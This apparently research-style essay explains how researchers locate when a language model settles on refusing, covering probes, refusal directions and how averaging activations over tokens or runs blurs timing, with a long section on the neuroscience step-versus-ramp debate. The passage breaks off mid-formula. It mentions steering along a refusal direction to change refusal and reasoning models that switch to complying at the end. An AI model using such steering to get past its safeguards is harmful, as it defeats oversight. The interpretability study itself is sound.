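# When a language model decides to refuse: token position and the effects of averaging activations

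## Tokens, activations and the decision to refuse

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Companies that turn such a model into a chat assistant train it to turn down certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A reply that turns down a request is a refusal, and a reply that goes along with it is compliance.

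A language model writes its reply one token at a time, so there should be some point at which it becomes settled whether the model will refuse or comply. Researchers look for that point in the model's activations, and they average them because there are so many. An average over the whole answer cannot show by itself when the model settled on refusing or complying, because a mean is the same whatever order its values come in. Researchers also use averages that keep some record of time, but they mean quite different things by "settled".

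### How a request becomes an answer

A language model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software for running open models, describes how the software converts messages into this sequence. It wraps each message in control tokens that mark whose turn it is. The format can differ even between two models built on the same base model. After the user's request, the software usually adds a few tokens that open the model's turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

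*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "template region" for the formatting tokens between the request and the start of the output. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because they come after the request and can take in information from it. Formatting tokens before the request carry no information about it.

At the last token of the template region, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. In an ordinary chat model, the first token picked begins the answer the user sees. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning text between special markers, and then its final answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and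 Arora, 2026) classifies generations as refusals or compliances by the final answer alone.

One complete generation from one prompt is a run. Since the picks are random, the same prompt can produce one run that refuses and another that complies. (Some experiments make the software always take the likeliest token. Then the prompt fixes the entire output, and it makes little sense to ask at which token the outcome stopped being open.)

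### What an activation can contain

The model processes each token through a stack of layers. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, a layer updates the activation xᵢ of token i in two steps:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Only attention brings in information from other tokens, and at token i it can use only that token and the ones before it. The activation at token 40 therefore cannot contain the word that the software will pick at token 41, though it can contain whatever makes that word likely.

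A language model produces one activation per layer for each token. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examines Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with 32 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation. A 500-token answer from this model yields 16,000 activations, or about 41 million numbers.

This also means that "when" can refer to either a layer or a token position. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that in a 28-layer model, "sorry" became the top prediction only around the 22nd or 23rd layer. The model runs through all of these layers to compute a single token. Averaging over tokens affects the second sense of "when", the position in the sequence.

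### Probes and differences of means

To get from 2,560 numbers to a statement about refusal, researchers mostly use one of two tools.

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researcher collects activations from runs whose outcome is known and adjusts w and b until p is high for runs that ended in refusal and low for the rest. The researcher then tests the probe on activations that were not used to fit it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses this formula to predict a different outcome, illustrates a pitfall in this test. Activations from one chain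 of thought strongly resemble each other, so a fair test has to keep all tokens of a question together, either in the training data or in the test data. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The difference of means needs no training. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through a model, took the mean activation of each group at one layer and one token of the template region, and subtracted:

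r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result r is a refusal direction. The dot product of a new activation with r gives a refusal score for that token. Arditi and colleagues found, across 13 open chat models, that altering activations along such a direction changes whether the model refuses.

The two tools can give different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a difference of means depends only on the centers of the two groups, while a logistic-regression probe (the kind in the formula above) uses every training example and can find a direction that separates the groups better.

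The choice of groups matters at least as much. Harmful and harmless requests differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses them, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models have a distinct direction for each. An axis built from these two groups may therefore partly track harmfulness. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) instead compare prompts the model consistently refuses with prompts it consistently complies with. This comes closer to isolating refusal, but the prompts a model always refuses are presumably mostly harmful, so the groups still differ in harmfulness too.

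### Three averages that are easy to confuse

Fix one layer, and write h(t, n) for the activation at token t of run n.

A within-run average is the mean activation over the tokens of a single run, [h(1, n) + … + h(T, n)] / T for a run of T tokens. Averaging this way is common. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the characters that models adopt, averages over all response tokens, which seems reasonable for a character that lasts the whole answer. The method is poorly suited to something that happens at one token, because the mean does not show where a brief change occurred, and how much of the change remains depends on the length of the run and where the change falls.

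An across-run average is the mean over many runs at the same token position t, [h(t, 1) + … + h(t, N)] / N for N runs. Computing it at every position gives a curve over time. Neuroscientists do the same with trial averaging, where a trial is one repetition of an experiment. *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence* shows the standard procedure, which is to align the recorded nerve impulses to an event, divide time into bins of 5 or 10 milliseconds, and average the count in each bin across trials. In a language model, a run corresponds to a trial, and token position corresponds to time since the event. The averaged curve doesn't show how individual runs behaved, so it can rise smoothly even if no single run did.

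Runs also differ in length far more than most laboratory trials. Many researchers therefore use normalized position, a token's place as a fraction of its run. Ri and colleagues pick 100 evenly spaced positions from every chain of thought. This makes the curves comparable but introduces another distortion. If the outcome were always decided at token 50, the change would appear at 25% of a 200-token chain and at 2.5% of a 2,000-token one.

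A refusal direction is built from class means, each of which is the mean over all members of a group, such as all harmful requests. A class mean can look the same as an across-run average, since Arditi and colleagues average over many prompts at one position, but it is used to define an axis. A researcher can then score every token of one run along that axis without further averaging, so building the direction from class means does not by itself blur the timing of the scores. The axis may still be a bad one for some tokens, for example if it comes from the template region and someone applies it deep inside a chain of thought.

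Researchers combine these operations. Yamaguchi and colleagues first average over tokens within each input, using either the tokens at the end of the prompt or the entire chain of thought, and then take class means. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses all three. It builds persona axes from means over response tokens and over groups of responses, then plots the similarity to each axis, averaged at each normalized position. Readers who see "mean activation" in a paper therefore have to check what the mean is taken over.

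### What it means for a refusal to be "decided"

Two careful researchers could place a model's decision to refuse at different tokens, even without averaging activations, because "decision" can refer to at least four separate findings.

The weakest claim is that someone can predict the outcome from the activations. Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the first token of the chain of thought and predicted the eventual refusal or compliance with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. This shows that the activations contain information about the outcome, but not whether the model uses it.

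A chat model's output probabilities also favor either refusal or compliance, which is easy to measure because the two kinds of answer tend to open with different words. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests, while the most likely first token after harmless ones was "Here", at 0.26. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measures the gap between the pooled scores of a list of refusal openers and a list of compliance openers.

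"Decided" can also mean that the outcome no longer changes when the model writes the rest again. The researcher keeps the first part of a run, lets the model regenerate what follows several times, and counts how often it refuses. The commitment point is the earliest position after which the outcome stays the same under such a test, and the test has to be stated, because different tests give different points. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, has a related definition for arithmetic. He interrupts the reasoning at every natural break, asks for the answer at once, and looks for

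k* = the smallest k such that the answer is correct at break k and at every later break

One late slip moves k* to the end, so the number of checks and the noise in each of them affect the result.

The last sense is causal, meaning that changing the activation changes the outcome. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a direction in the activations at the last token before a model's reasoning that predicts its yes-or-no answer, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Pushing activations along this direction flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. This is good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but weaker evidence about when the model decides, because they applied the push at every token after the prompt, not only at the token they had used for prediction.

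### Why the four come apart

Dalton's arithmetic experiment shows that a model can have the right answer early without holding on to it. He tested three training stages of one 7-billion-parameter model on four- and six-digit addition. The model could often give the right sum straight after the prompt, before any reasoning. Accuracy then fell as the reasoning began and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, the answer was correct and stayed correct in at most 18.8% of cases in any condition. Part of the drop may come from interrupting the model to get an answer, because a model cut off mid-calculation tends to give a partial result. Still, anyone who looked only at the first answer would have concluded that the model decided at the very start.

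Readouts can predict refusal before output probabilities do for a simpler reason. The probabilities are computed from the activation, so the activation holds at least as much information as they do, and the top-ranked choice holds less than the probabilities. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example that also applies to refusal. Suppose the score for complying is always 5, while the score for refusing is 3 in runs that will end in refusal and 1 in all others. Complying always ranks first, yet the refusing score alone predicts the outcome perfectly.

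A probe may also be detecting the next word rather than a decision. Han and colleagues gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and probed the activation at the token just before the reasoning named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, their probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time and the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In a test of Qwen3-8B that used multiple-choice questions and a different probe, however, the final answer was easier to identify than the upcoming candidate.

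Confusing the next phrase with the outcome does little harm in a chat model, where "I'm sorry" is both, but it matters much more inside a chain of thought. Ri and colleagues partly checked for this by showing that the first reasoning word itself predicted almost nothing about the outcome. Their probe could still be picking up the few words after it.

Causal tests and probes can give different results. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count from late activations that no longer affected the prediction. Middle-layer activations did affect the prediction, although probes recovered little from them.

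### Where a refusal can be decided

A chat model without reasoning has little room to decide late, because its first generated token is already part of the reply, and a reply that begins with an apology nearly always continues as a refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore place the decision at the boundary between prompt and response. This is a good approximation, but *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, found that adding a harmfulness signal to the activations in a single pass had no lasting effect on the output, while adding it again at every generated token restored much of the refusal behavior. Refusal may therefore still depend on the signal during writing, even when the outcome is predictable before the first word.

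In a reasoning model, the chain of thought begins at the same boundary and may run for hundreds or thousands of tokens before the final answer. The model could decide whether to refuse as the reasoning begins, at any sentence within it, or at the transition to the final answer. Running the same prompt many times only partly narrows this down. If the model refuses in some runs and complies in others, the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. If it refuses in every run, it may have been committed from the start, or, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, it may have decided during the reasoning and reached the same result each time.

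## What averaging does to a change at one moment

To tell whether a model committed early or decided during its reasoning, a researcher has to follow some signal, such as a refusal score, through the run. Invented scores are enough to calculate how much of a change in that signal remains after averaging. In the examples here, a score of 1 at a token points to refusal and 0 points to compliance.

### Averaging over one run

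A hypothetical 200-token run ends in compliance. It scores 1 for the first 180 tokens and 0 for the last 20, so its mean is 180/200 = 0.90. A second hypothetical run scores 0.90 at every token and has the same mean. Someone who saved only the two means would have no reason to expect different outcomes.

The mean of the 200 scores is 0.90 whether the 20 low scores are at the start, at the end or scattered singly through the run. The same drop lowers the mean less in a longer run, so if it covered the last 20 tokens of a 2,000-token run, the mean would be 0.99.

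*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models whose refusal score falls abruptly at the last few tokens before the final answer. The paper interprets the fall as a switch from rejecting a harmful request to complying with it. Because the fall spans only a few tokens, it would barely change the mean score over the whole chain of thought.

A moving average keeps some of the timing of a change but blurs it. If each point is the mean of the latest 20 tokens, a sudden step becomes a ramp 20 tokens long. A mean over all tokens so far blurs it more. Suppose the score is 0 for the first 100 tokens and 1 from then on. After t > 100 tokens, the mean is (t − 100)/t, which doesn't reach 0.5 until 100 tokens after the change.

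Papers also differ in what they average. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes mean pooling as averaging the activations into one vector, which a probe can then score. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), mean pooling means scoring every token and then averaging the scores. For a linear score w · h + b, the two give the same number:

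[(w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · h_N + b)] / N = w · [(h₁ + … + h_N) / N] + b

Scoring first is still the better habit, because it leaves a score for every token that the researcher can plot before averaging.

The equality fails once a sigmoid turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose four tokens each have a linear score of −2 and a fifth has a score of 13. The mean score is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73. Applying the sigmoid to each token first gives 0.12 four times and almost exactly 1 once, for a mean of 0.30. With a cutoff at 0.5, the same run counts as a refusal if the scores are averaged first, but as compliance if the sigmoid is applied first. The sigmoid limits how much a single extreme token can contribute, whereas in a mean of raw activations one such token can outweigh all the rest.

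### Averaging over many runs

Suppose that every run starts at 0, jumps to 1 at a token that can differ between runs, and stays there. At token t, every run is at either 0 or 1, so the average across runs is F(t), the fraction that have jumped by token t.

If the jumps are spread evenly over tokens 1 to 100, F(t) = t/100, a straight ramp. At token 50 the average is 0.5, a value that no single run takes. In *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) point out that steps at scattered times can average to the same ramp as signals that drift upward at random, so neuroscientists have argued over which of the two their recordings contain.

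If each run changes in a single step, the averaged curve shows when the steps happen. Its rise from one token to the next is the share of runs that step there, and the token where it crosses 0.5 is the median step time. But runs that ramp up gradually can produce the same curve, so the curve doesn't show whether the runs are steps or ramps.

Averaging obscures brief changes more than lasting ones. If the score rises from 0 to 1 for only 10 tokens, at a random place in each 200-token run, the average across runs is about 0.05 at nearly every position, even though the score reaches 1 in every run.

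With less scatter, the average keeps a peak but gives it the wrong shape. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) shows this with chemical spectra of 40 wines, in which acidity shifts the peaks sideways. The peaks in the average spectrum are lower than almost all the individual peaks and much wider, with a step partway down one side that no single wine's spectrum has.

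### Using the spread between runs

Since the average hides the shape of single runs, the next thing to look at is how much the runs differ from each other. For runs that step once from 0 to 1, the variance at token t is

F(t) × (1 − F(t))

If each run steps from 0 to 1, the variance across runs is 0 before any run has stepped, 0.25 when half of them have, and 0 again when all have. If the runs were identical ramps, the variance would be 0 throughout. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity …* (Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to test for steps in brain signals in mice. If single trials contain steps, the variance should peak when half of the steps have occurred.

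Ramps are rarely identical, though. If runs climb at different rates, their scores spread apart and the variance rises too. If they all level off at the same height, the variance then falls again, much as it does for steps. If scores lay strictly between 0 and 1 and had no noise, ramps would always give less variance than steps with the same average. But a raw refusal score has no fixed floor or ceiling, and noise adds to the variance, so this comparison is hard to use in practice.

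Even a perfect match with the formula would not prove that each run steps only once. Suppose that at each token t, a run's score is 1 with probability t/100 and 0 otherwise, regardless of its earlier scores. These runs would switch back and forth between 0 and 1, but their average and variance would be the same as for runs with a single step.

The covariance between two tokens separates these cases. It measures whether runs that are above average at token t are also above average at a later token u. A run that has stepped by t has certainly stepped by u, so both scores are 1 in a fraction F(t) of runs. Subtracting the product of the two averages gives, for t before u,

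F(t) − F(t) × F(u) = F(t) × (1 − F(u))

Dividing by the two standard deviations turns this into a correlation. For evenly spread steps, the correlation between tokens 25 and 75 is 0.33. Here is how that compares with other invented runs whose average is also t/100:

| What each run does | Variance at token t | Correlation, tokens 25 and 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps once, at a random token | Peaks halfway | 0.33 |
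| Climbs steadily, at its own rate | Grows with t² | 1 |
| Drifts at random around the average ramp | Grows with t | 0.58 |
| Flickers independently between 0 and 1 | Peaks halfway | 0 |

Churchland, Kiani and colleagues apply this reasoning to neurons in *Variance as a Signature of Neural Computations during Decision Making*. In their simulations, the variance of ramps with random slopes grows quadratically with time, and the values at different times are nearly perfectly correlated. With random drift, the variance grows linearly, and the correlation between two times weakens as they get further apart.

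Two complications also apply to language models. Noise that is independent from token to token increases the variance at each token but does not change the covariance between tokens, so it pulls every correlation in the table toward 0. Churchland and colleagues correct for this by estimating the variance that comes from irregular nerve firing and subtracting it. The second complication is that if some prompts have higher scores than others throughout, scores at different tokens will correlate across runs for that reason alone. Comparing runs of the same prompt, or first subtracting each prompt's average curve, corrects for this.

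Another approach is to find the step in each run, align the runs on it and average again. As Hamilos and colleagues note, true steps should then average to a clear step rather than a ramp. This is a good test, but the search can also produce a step in the average when the runs contain none. If someone aligns a thousand runs of pure noise on the largest jump in each, the average will show a jump because the search selected for one. A fair test would put simulated noisy ramps through the same procedure and check whether the real runs give a sharper step.

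The expression F(1 − F) also turns up when researchers study outcomes instead of scores. Ri and colleagues cut chains of thought short, generate eight final answers from each cut-off piece and compute 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. The result is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. (For a fair coin the expected value is 0.875, since eight tosses often don't split evenly.)

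They compute this value for each piece of reasoning before taking the mean, and the order matters. Suppose half the pieces always lead to refusal and the other half always lead to compliance. Pooling the answers first gives q = 0.5 and a value of 1, which wrongly suggests that the reasoning doesn't settle the outcome. Computing the value for each piece first gives a mean of 0, which is correct because every piece fixes its outcome.

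### Runs of different lengths

Averaging across runs requires a decision about which tokens correspond. With runs of different lengths there is no neutral way to make it.

In two hypothetical runs of 100 and 1,000 tokens, the score switches from 0 to 1 fifty tokens before the end. The short run switches at normalized position 0.50 and the long one at 0.95. Their average is 0 up to 0.50, then 0.5 until 0.95, then 1. This looks like a two-stage change with a long plateau, but neither run has a plateau at 0.5.

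Averaging many such runs turns the plateau into a slope. If lengths are spread evenly from 100 to 1,000 tokens, 11% of the runs have switched by position 0.75, 44% by 0.90 and all of them by 0.95. The average looks like a shift that speeds up over the second half of the reasoning, although every run switches in a single token.

Counting tokens backward from the end fixes the problem in this example, because both runs then switch at the same position and their average is a single step. Counting forward from the start makes the problem worse. The average rises to 0.5 after token 50, falls back to 0 at token 101 only because the short run has no more tokens to average, and rises to 1 after token 950.

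*Time-warping analysis for biological signals* (Krotov, Sharif Razavian and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates both kinds of damage on synthetic curves. Aligning the curves at the start and padding the short ones with missing values produced a peak that was not in the original curves. Stretching them all to the same length typically made the average peaks too low and too wide.

Aligning on the end works in the invented example only because the switch comes at a fixed distance from the end. Counting from the start would work if the switch always came 50 tokens in, and normalized position would work if it always came halfway through. Marron and colleagues classify these differences between curves as uniform shifts and uniform scaling, and which one applies depends on the process under study. Nobody knows in advance which applies to refusal, so it seems sensible to plot the average all three ways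 and see which gives the sharpest transition.

Normalized position does line up the first tokens of all runs, and also the last. This is why a drop at the very end, like the one in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, can survive on that paper's scale from 0 to 100. The researcher still has to sample the end finely enough. Ri and colleagues read the activation at token

1 + ⌊t(τ − 1)/99⌋, for t = 0, 1, …, 99

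where τ is the number of tokens in the chain of thought and the brackets mean rounding down. In a chain of 10,000 tokens, neighboring samples are 101 tokens apart. A change within the last hundred tokens would show up in the final sample alone, and a brief dip could fall between two samples and leave no trace.

Grouping runs by length reduces the mismatch. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) puts its probe's outputs on a common scale from 0 to 1 but averages them only within groups of similar length. Among runs of 900 to 1,000 tokens, a switch 50 tokens before the end falls between 0.944 and 0.950, so little blurring remains.

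A more flexible method is to stretch each part of a run separately so that key events line up across runs. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* does this for animals that worked at their own pace, aligning five events in every trial, including reward delivery. For a reasoning model, the obvious points to align would be the end of the prompt, the start of the reasoning and the start of the final answer.

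### What averaging gains

Researchers accept these distortions because single measurements are noisy. Milekovic and Mehring (2016) explain in *Variance Based Measure for Optimization of Parametric Realignment Algorithms* that averaging nerve recordings over trials reduces noise and dampens signals unrelated to the event of interest. Averaging over tokens has the same effect.

Suppose a run has N tokens, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. A coming refusal raises the score by d on k of those tokens. Averaging over the run shrinks the signal to kd/N, because the other tokens dilute it, and shrinks the noise to σ/√N. The ratio of signal to noise is then

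(k/√N) × (d/σ)

At a single token that carries the signal, the ratio is d/σ, so the mean is clearer than that token whenever k is larger than √N. The break-even point is 20 tokens (5%) in a run of 400 and 100 tokens (1%) in a run of 10,000. Averaging does dilute the signal, but the signal has to be quite brief before a single token is clearer than the mean, even when the researcher knows exactly which token to read.

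Neighboring tokens are not independent, so averaging removes less noise. If 400 tokens are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of 10 instead of 20, and the break-even point rises from 20 tokens to 40.

A researcher who knows which k tokens carry the signal can do better by averaging only those, which gives a ratio of √k × (d/σ). If 100 of 400 tokens carry the signal, averaging the whole run gives 5 times the ratio of a single signal-carrying token, and averaging only those 100 gives 10 times.

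Averaging over the tokens in a run can make it clearer whether the run contains the signal, but it doesn't show when the signal began. Averaging across runs at each token position can help with timing. Averaging a hundred runs cuts independent noise tenfold at every position and keeps the tokens in order, so a change that comes at the same position in every run is easier to see. If the position varies between runs, the average still reduces the noise but spreads the change over several tokens.

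### Taking the maximum

When a signal may occupy only a few tokens, one alternative to averaging is to keep the highest score in the run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does something similar for long inputs, replacing a weighted average with a maximum so that a small harmful portion isn't diluted.

Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because noise alone can produce high scores. Among 400 independent scores of pure noise, the highest is on average about 3 standard deviations (3σ) above the mean. A single signal token therefore has to rise well above 3σ to be noticeable. If the signal adds 5σ to one token, the maximum is usually high enough to detect it, while the mean over the run moves by only a quarter of its own standard deviation. If the signal instead adds 1σ to each of 100 tokens, the mean moves by 5 of its standard deviations and the maximum rises only slightly.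 Which rule is better depends on how brief and how strong the signal is.

The maximum also grows with length. With a cutoff at 3σ, pure noise triggers a false alarm in about 42% of 400-token runs and in more than 99% of 4,000-token runs. A cutoff tuned on short answers can therefore fail on long chains of thought even if the model hasn't changed.

Unlike the mean, the maximum identifies a token position, but in a run of pure noise that position is random. The maximum can also miss a drop in the score. In the invented run that scored 1 for 180 tokens and then 0 for 20, the maximum is 1, just as it would be if the score had never dropped. The minimum would be 0, which would reveal the drop.

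Taking the highest score also differs from taking the maximum of the activations. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* describes max pooling as keeping the largest value of each signal separately. The entries of the combined vector can then come from different tokens, and the vector may not match the activation at any token.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also describes a compromise, which is to average over every window of a fixed length and take the highest average. Suppose a signal adds 1σ to 20 consecutive tokens out of 400. The mean over all 400 tokens rises by one of its standard deviations. The average over the 20-token window that covers the signal rises by about 4.5 of its standard deviations, while the highest window average in pure noise typically reaches between 2 and 3. The position of the highest window also shows roughly where the signal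 occurred. However, the researcher has to choose the window length in advance, and a window much longer or shorter than the signal loses part of the gain.

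## Neuroscience: steps and ramps in single trials

Neuroscientists knew that steps occurring at different times can average to a smooth ramp well before anyone measured refusal in language models. In one well-studied area of the monkey brain, activity averaged over trials climbs smoothly while the animal decides, and researchers have argued for over a decade about whether activity in a single trial ramps or steps. The answer kept changing with the details of the statistical models, and became clearer once researchers could record many neurons at once.

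### The random-dot task

In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a patch of dots, some moving in the same direction and the rest moving at random. The monkey reports the shared direction by moving its eyes to one of two targets. The task is easier when a larger share of the dots move together, and this share is called the coherence. In some versions the experimenter decides how long the dots stay on the screen, and in reaction-time versions the monkey answers when it is ready.

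Researchers record from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex. Each LIP neuron responds to one part of the visual field, its response field, and the researchers place one target inside that field and the other outside. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (2012), a review, reports that the firing rate, averaged over trials, typically ramps up before the monkey chooses the target inside the field and down before it chooses the other. The ramps are steeper when the motion is stronger. Just before an eye movement into the field, the rate reaches about the same level regardless of motion strength.

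This looks a lot like a running total of evidence. The usual mathematical version is the drift-diffusion model, in which a decision variable x changes at each moment by

x(t + 1) = x(t) + μ + σε(t)

Here μ is the drift, which depends on the strength and direction of the motion, and ε(t) is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decision ends when x reaches a bound. With stronger motion, x reaches a bound sooner and is less likely to reach the wrong one, so the model explains both the speed and the accuracy of decisions.

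Before any trial has reached a bound, the average of x over trials is the starting value plus μt, a straight ramp that shows only the drift because the noise cancels. So even if this model is right, no single trial looks like the average. Single trials wander, and this wandering (the diffusion) makes the monkey choose differently when the same motion strength is repeated. Jumps at scattered times also average to a ramp, so the average can't show whether the brain accumulates anything gradually.

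### Fitting both shapes to single neurons

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tried to settle this with spike times from single trials. They fitted two models to each of 40 LIP neurons whose average responses ramped.

In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a random walk with drift until it hits an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate starts at an undecided level and jumps once, at a random time, to a higher or lower level. Motion strength affects the timing and direction of the jump.

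Researchers cannot observe a neuron's firing rate directly. A neuron firing 20 times a second produces about ten spikes in half a second, which is too few to show how the rate changes during that time. Both models therefore treat the rate as hidden and the spikes as random events whose probability depends on it. To judge a model, Latimer and colleagues used random sampling to account for all the paths of the hidden rate that could have produced the observed spikes.

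They compared the models using the deviance information criterion, which scores a model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for flexibility. Stepping scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons. By convention, a difference of more than 10 counts as strong support. By that standard, stepping had strong support in 25 neurons, ramping in 6, and neither in the other 9.

The stepping model also fit the variance across trials better. Both models reproduced the average firing rates fairly well, with an R² of 0.94 for stepping and 0.78 for ramping. For the variance, the stepping model's R² was 0.40 and the ramping model's was −0.49, which is worse than predicting a constant. The ramping model did especially badly on trials with strong motion away from the response field, where the real variance fell over time.

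Latimer and colleagues also aligned the trials on the inferred steps and found flat firing rates before and after the step. They acknowledged that this alone did not rule out ramps. They had stronger evidence from the direction of the inferred step, which predicted the monkey's choice better than the spike count did, even though they had fitted the model without using the choices.

They allowed that the accumulation account could still be right in two ways. Neurons elsewhere might accumulate the evidence while LIP only receives the result. Or different LIP neurons might step at different times within the same trial, so that the activity of the population ramps even though individual neurons don't.

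### Was the comparison fair?

Ten neuroscientists, several of whom had run the experiments behind the accumulation account, objected in Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex …”*. Some of their objections drew on other experiments. If LIP neurons jumped when the decision ended, averages aligned to that moment should show a clear jump, but in reaction-time data they don't. On slow trials, the firing rate did not stay at a neutral level until just before the decision ended.

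Shadlen and colleagues argued against one-time jumps by pointing to experiments that replaced the dots with a sequence of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence. Firing rates moved up or down by graded amounts with each shape, and later shapes did not have smaller effects. If each neuron jumped once, at its own time during deliberation, later shapes should have affected the average less, because more neurons would already have jumped.

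They also criticized the model comparison. The dots stayed on for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the monkey was no more accurate on long trials than on short ones, so it probably used only part of the time. Their estimates of that time ranged from about 70 to 310 milliseconds. A ramp that short, starting at a different time in each trial, is hard to tell from a step. The stepping model allowed the jump to happen at any time in the trial, but the ramping model required the ramp to start at the same time in every trial. The stepping model may therefore have fit better because its timing could vary between trials.

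This seems like the most serious objection, and it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to brains. Shadlen and colleagues added that the original paper's simulations could produce evidence for stepping from data generated by diffusion. A supplementary analysis of reaction-time data also gave little support for stepping. By their count, only 10 of the neurons analyzed showed the relevant kind of ramp, and 4 of those favored diffusion.

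Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains …”*, replied that the critics were attacking extrapolations that the original report had not made. They maintained its finding that stepping described the spike trains of most neurons better than diffusion to a bound did. The reply is fair, but this finding is much weaker than the original title's claim that the spike trains "reveal discrete steps", because fitting the data better than one particular ramp model does not show that the steps are real.

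Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, showed that the comparison between stepping and ramping depends heavily on the choice of ramping model. They first made the spiking in both models more realistic, and stepping still described more neurons. They then gave the ramping model a baseline firing rate above zero and let the rate level off as the hidden variable grew. With these two changes, ramping described roughly as many neurons as stepping.

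For many neurons, though, the improved ramps contained a lot of diffusion. A random walk with large enough moves can cover most of its range in a short time, which makes it hard to distinguish from a step. Zoltowski and colleagues concluded that ramps and steps may be less distinct than they sound.

### Recording many neurons in one trial

Fitting one neuron at a time requires inferring a whole trajectory from a few spikes. Recording many similar neurons together would help, but this was difficult in LIP. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) explains that neurons with the same response field are not grouped together there, so an electrode in one spot picks up few of them. In *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) compare the single-neuron approach to studying how a flock of birds turns by watching one bird turn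 many times.

Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, used Neuropixels probes, which have recording sites packed closely enough to pick up many neurons at once. They recorded between 54 and 203 LIP neurons per session in two monkeys and combined them into one number for each moment of a trial:

S(t) = w₁r₁(t) + … + w_N r_N(t)

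Here rᵢ(t) is the firing rate of neuron i and wᵢ is its weight. They chose the weights in several ways, one of which was to find weights that made S rise as close to a straight line as possible, from −1 to 1, on every trial that ended in a particular choice. Even with these weights, the single-trial signals wandered up and down, and only their averages ramped. Other weights gave similar signals, including equal weights on only the neurons whose response fields covered one of the targets.

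Wandering could also be plain noise, so Steinemann and colleagues checked whether it matched diffusion. In pure diffusion, variance grows linearly, as described earlier, and the correlation between an early time s and a later time t is √(s/t). (For tokens 25 and 75, this is the 0.58 in the earlier table.) Over the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation, on trials with weak or no net motion, the data followed both patterns closely. The variance grew somewhat more slowly later, as it should if there is a bound. The comparison included one adjustable number, for the part of the variance that diffusion does not explain, so the match in the correlations is slightly weaker evidence for diffusion.

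Among trials with the same motion, a higher S also meant that the monkey was more likely to choose the corresponding target and, if it did, to respond sooner. This relationship grew stronger as the trial went on. Once the analysis accounted for S at 550 milliseconds, earlier values added much less to the prediction. A running total should behave like this, because the later total already contains the earlier one. The analysis used only trials in which the monkey took at least 670 milliseconds to respond, so the eye movement can't explain the result.

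This is fairly strong evidence for drift and diffusion in the population as a whole. It also means the smooth curve in the older papers was misleading, even though the accumulation account was broadly right.

### Averaging over neurons instead of trials

A weighted sum over neurons is an average too, so it may seem odd that it can recover what averaging over trials destroys. Suppose that each neuron's rate is a shared signal plus noise of its own:

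rᵢ(t, n) = x(t, n) + eᵢ(t, n)

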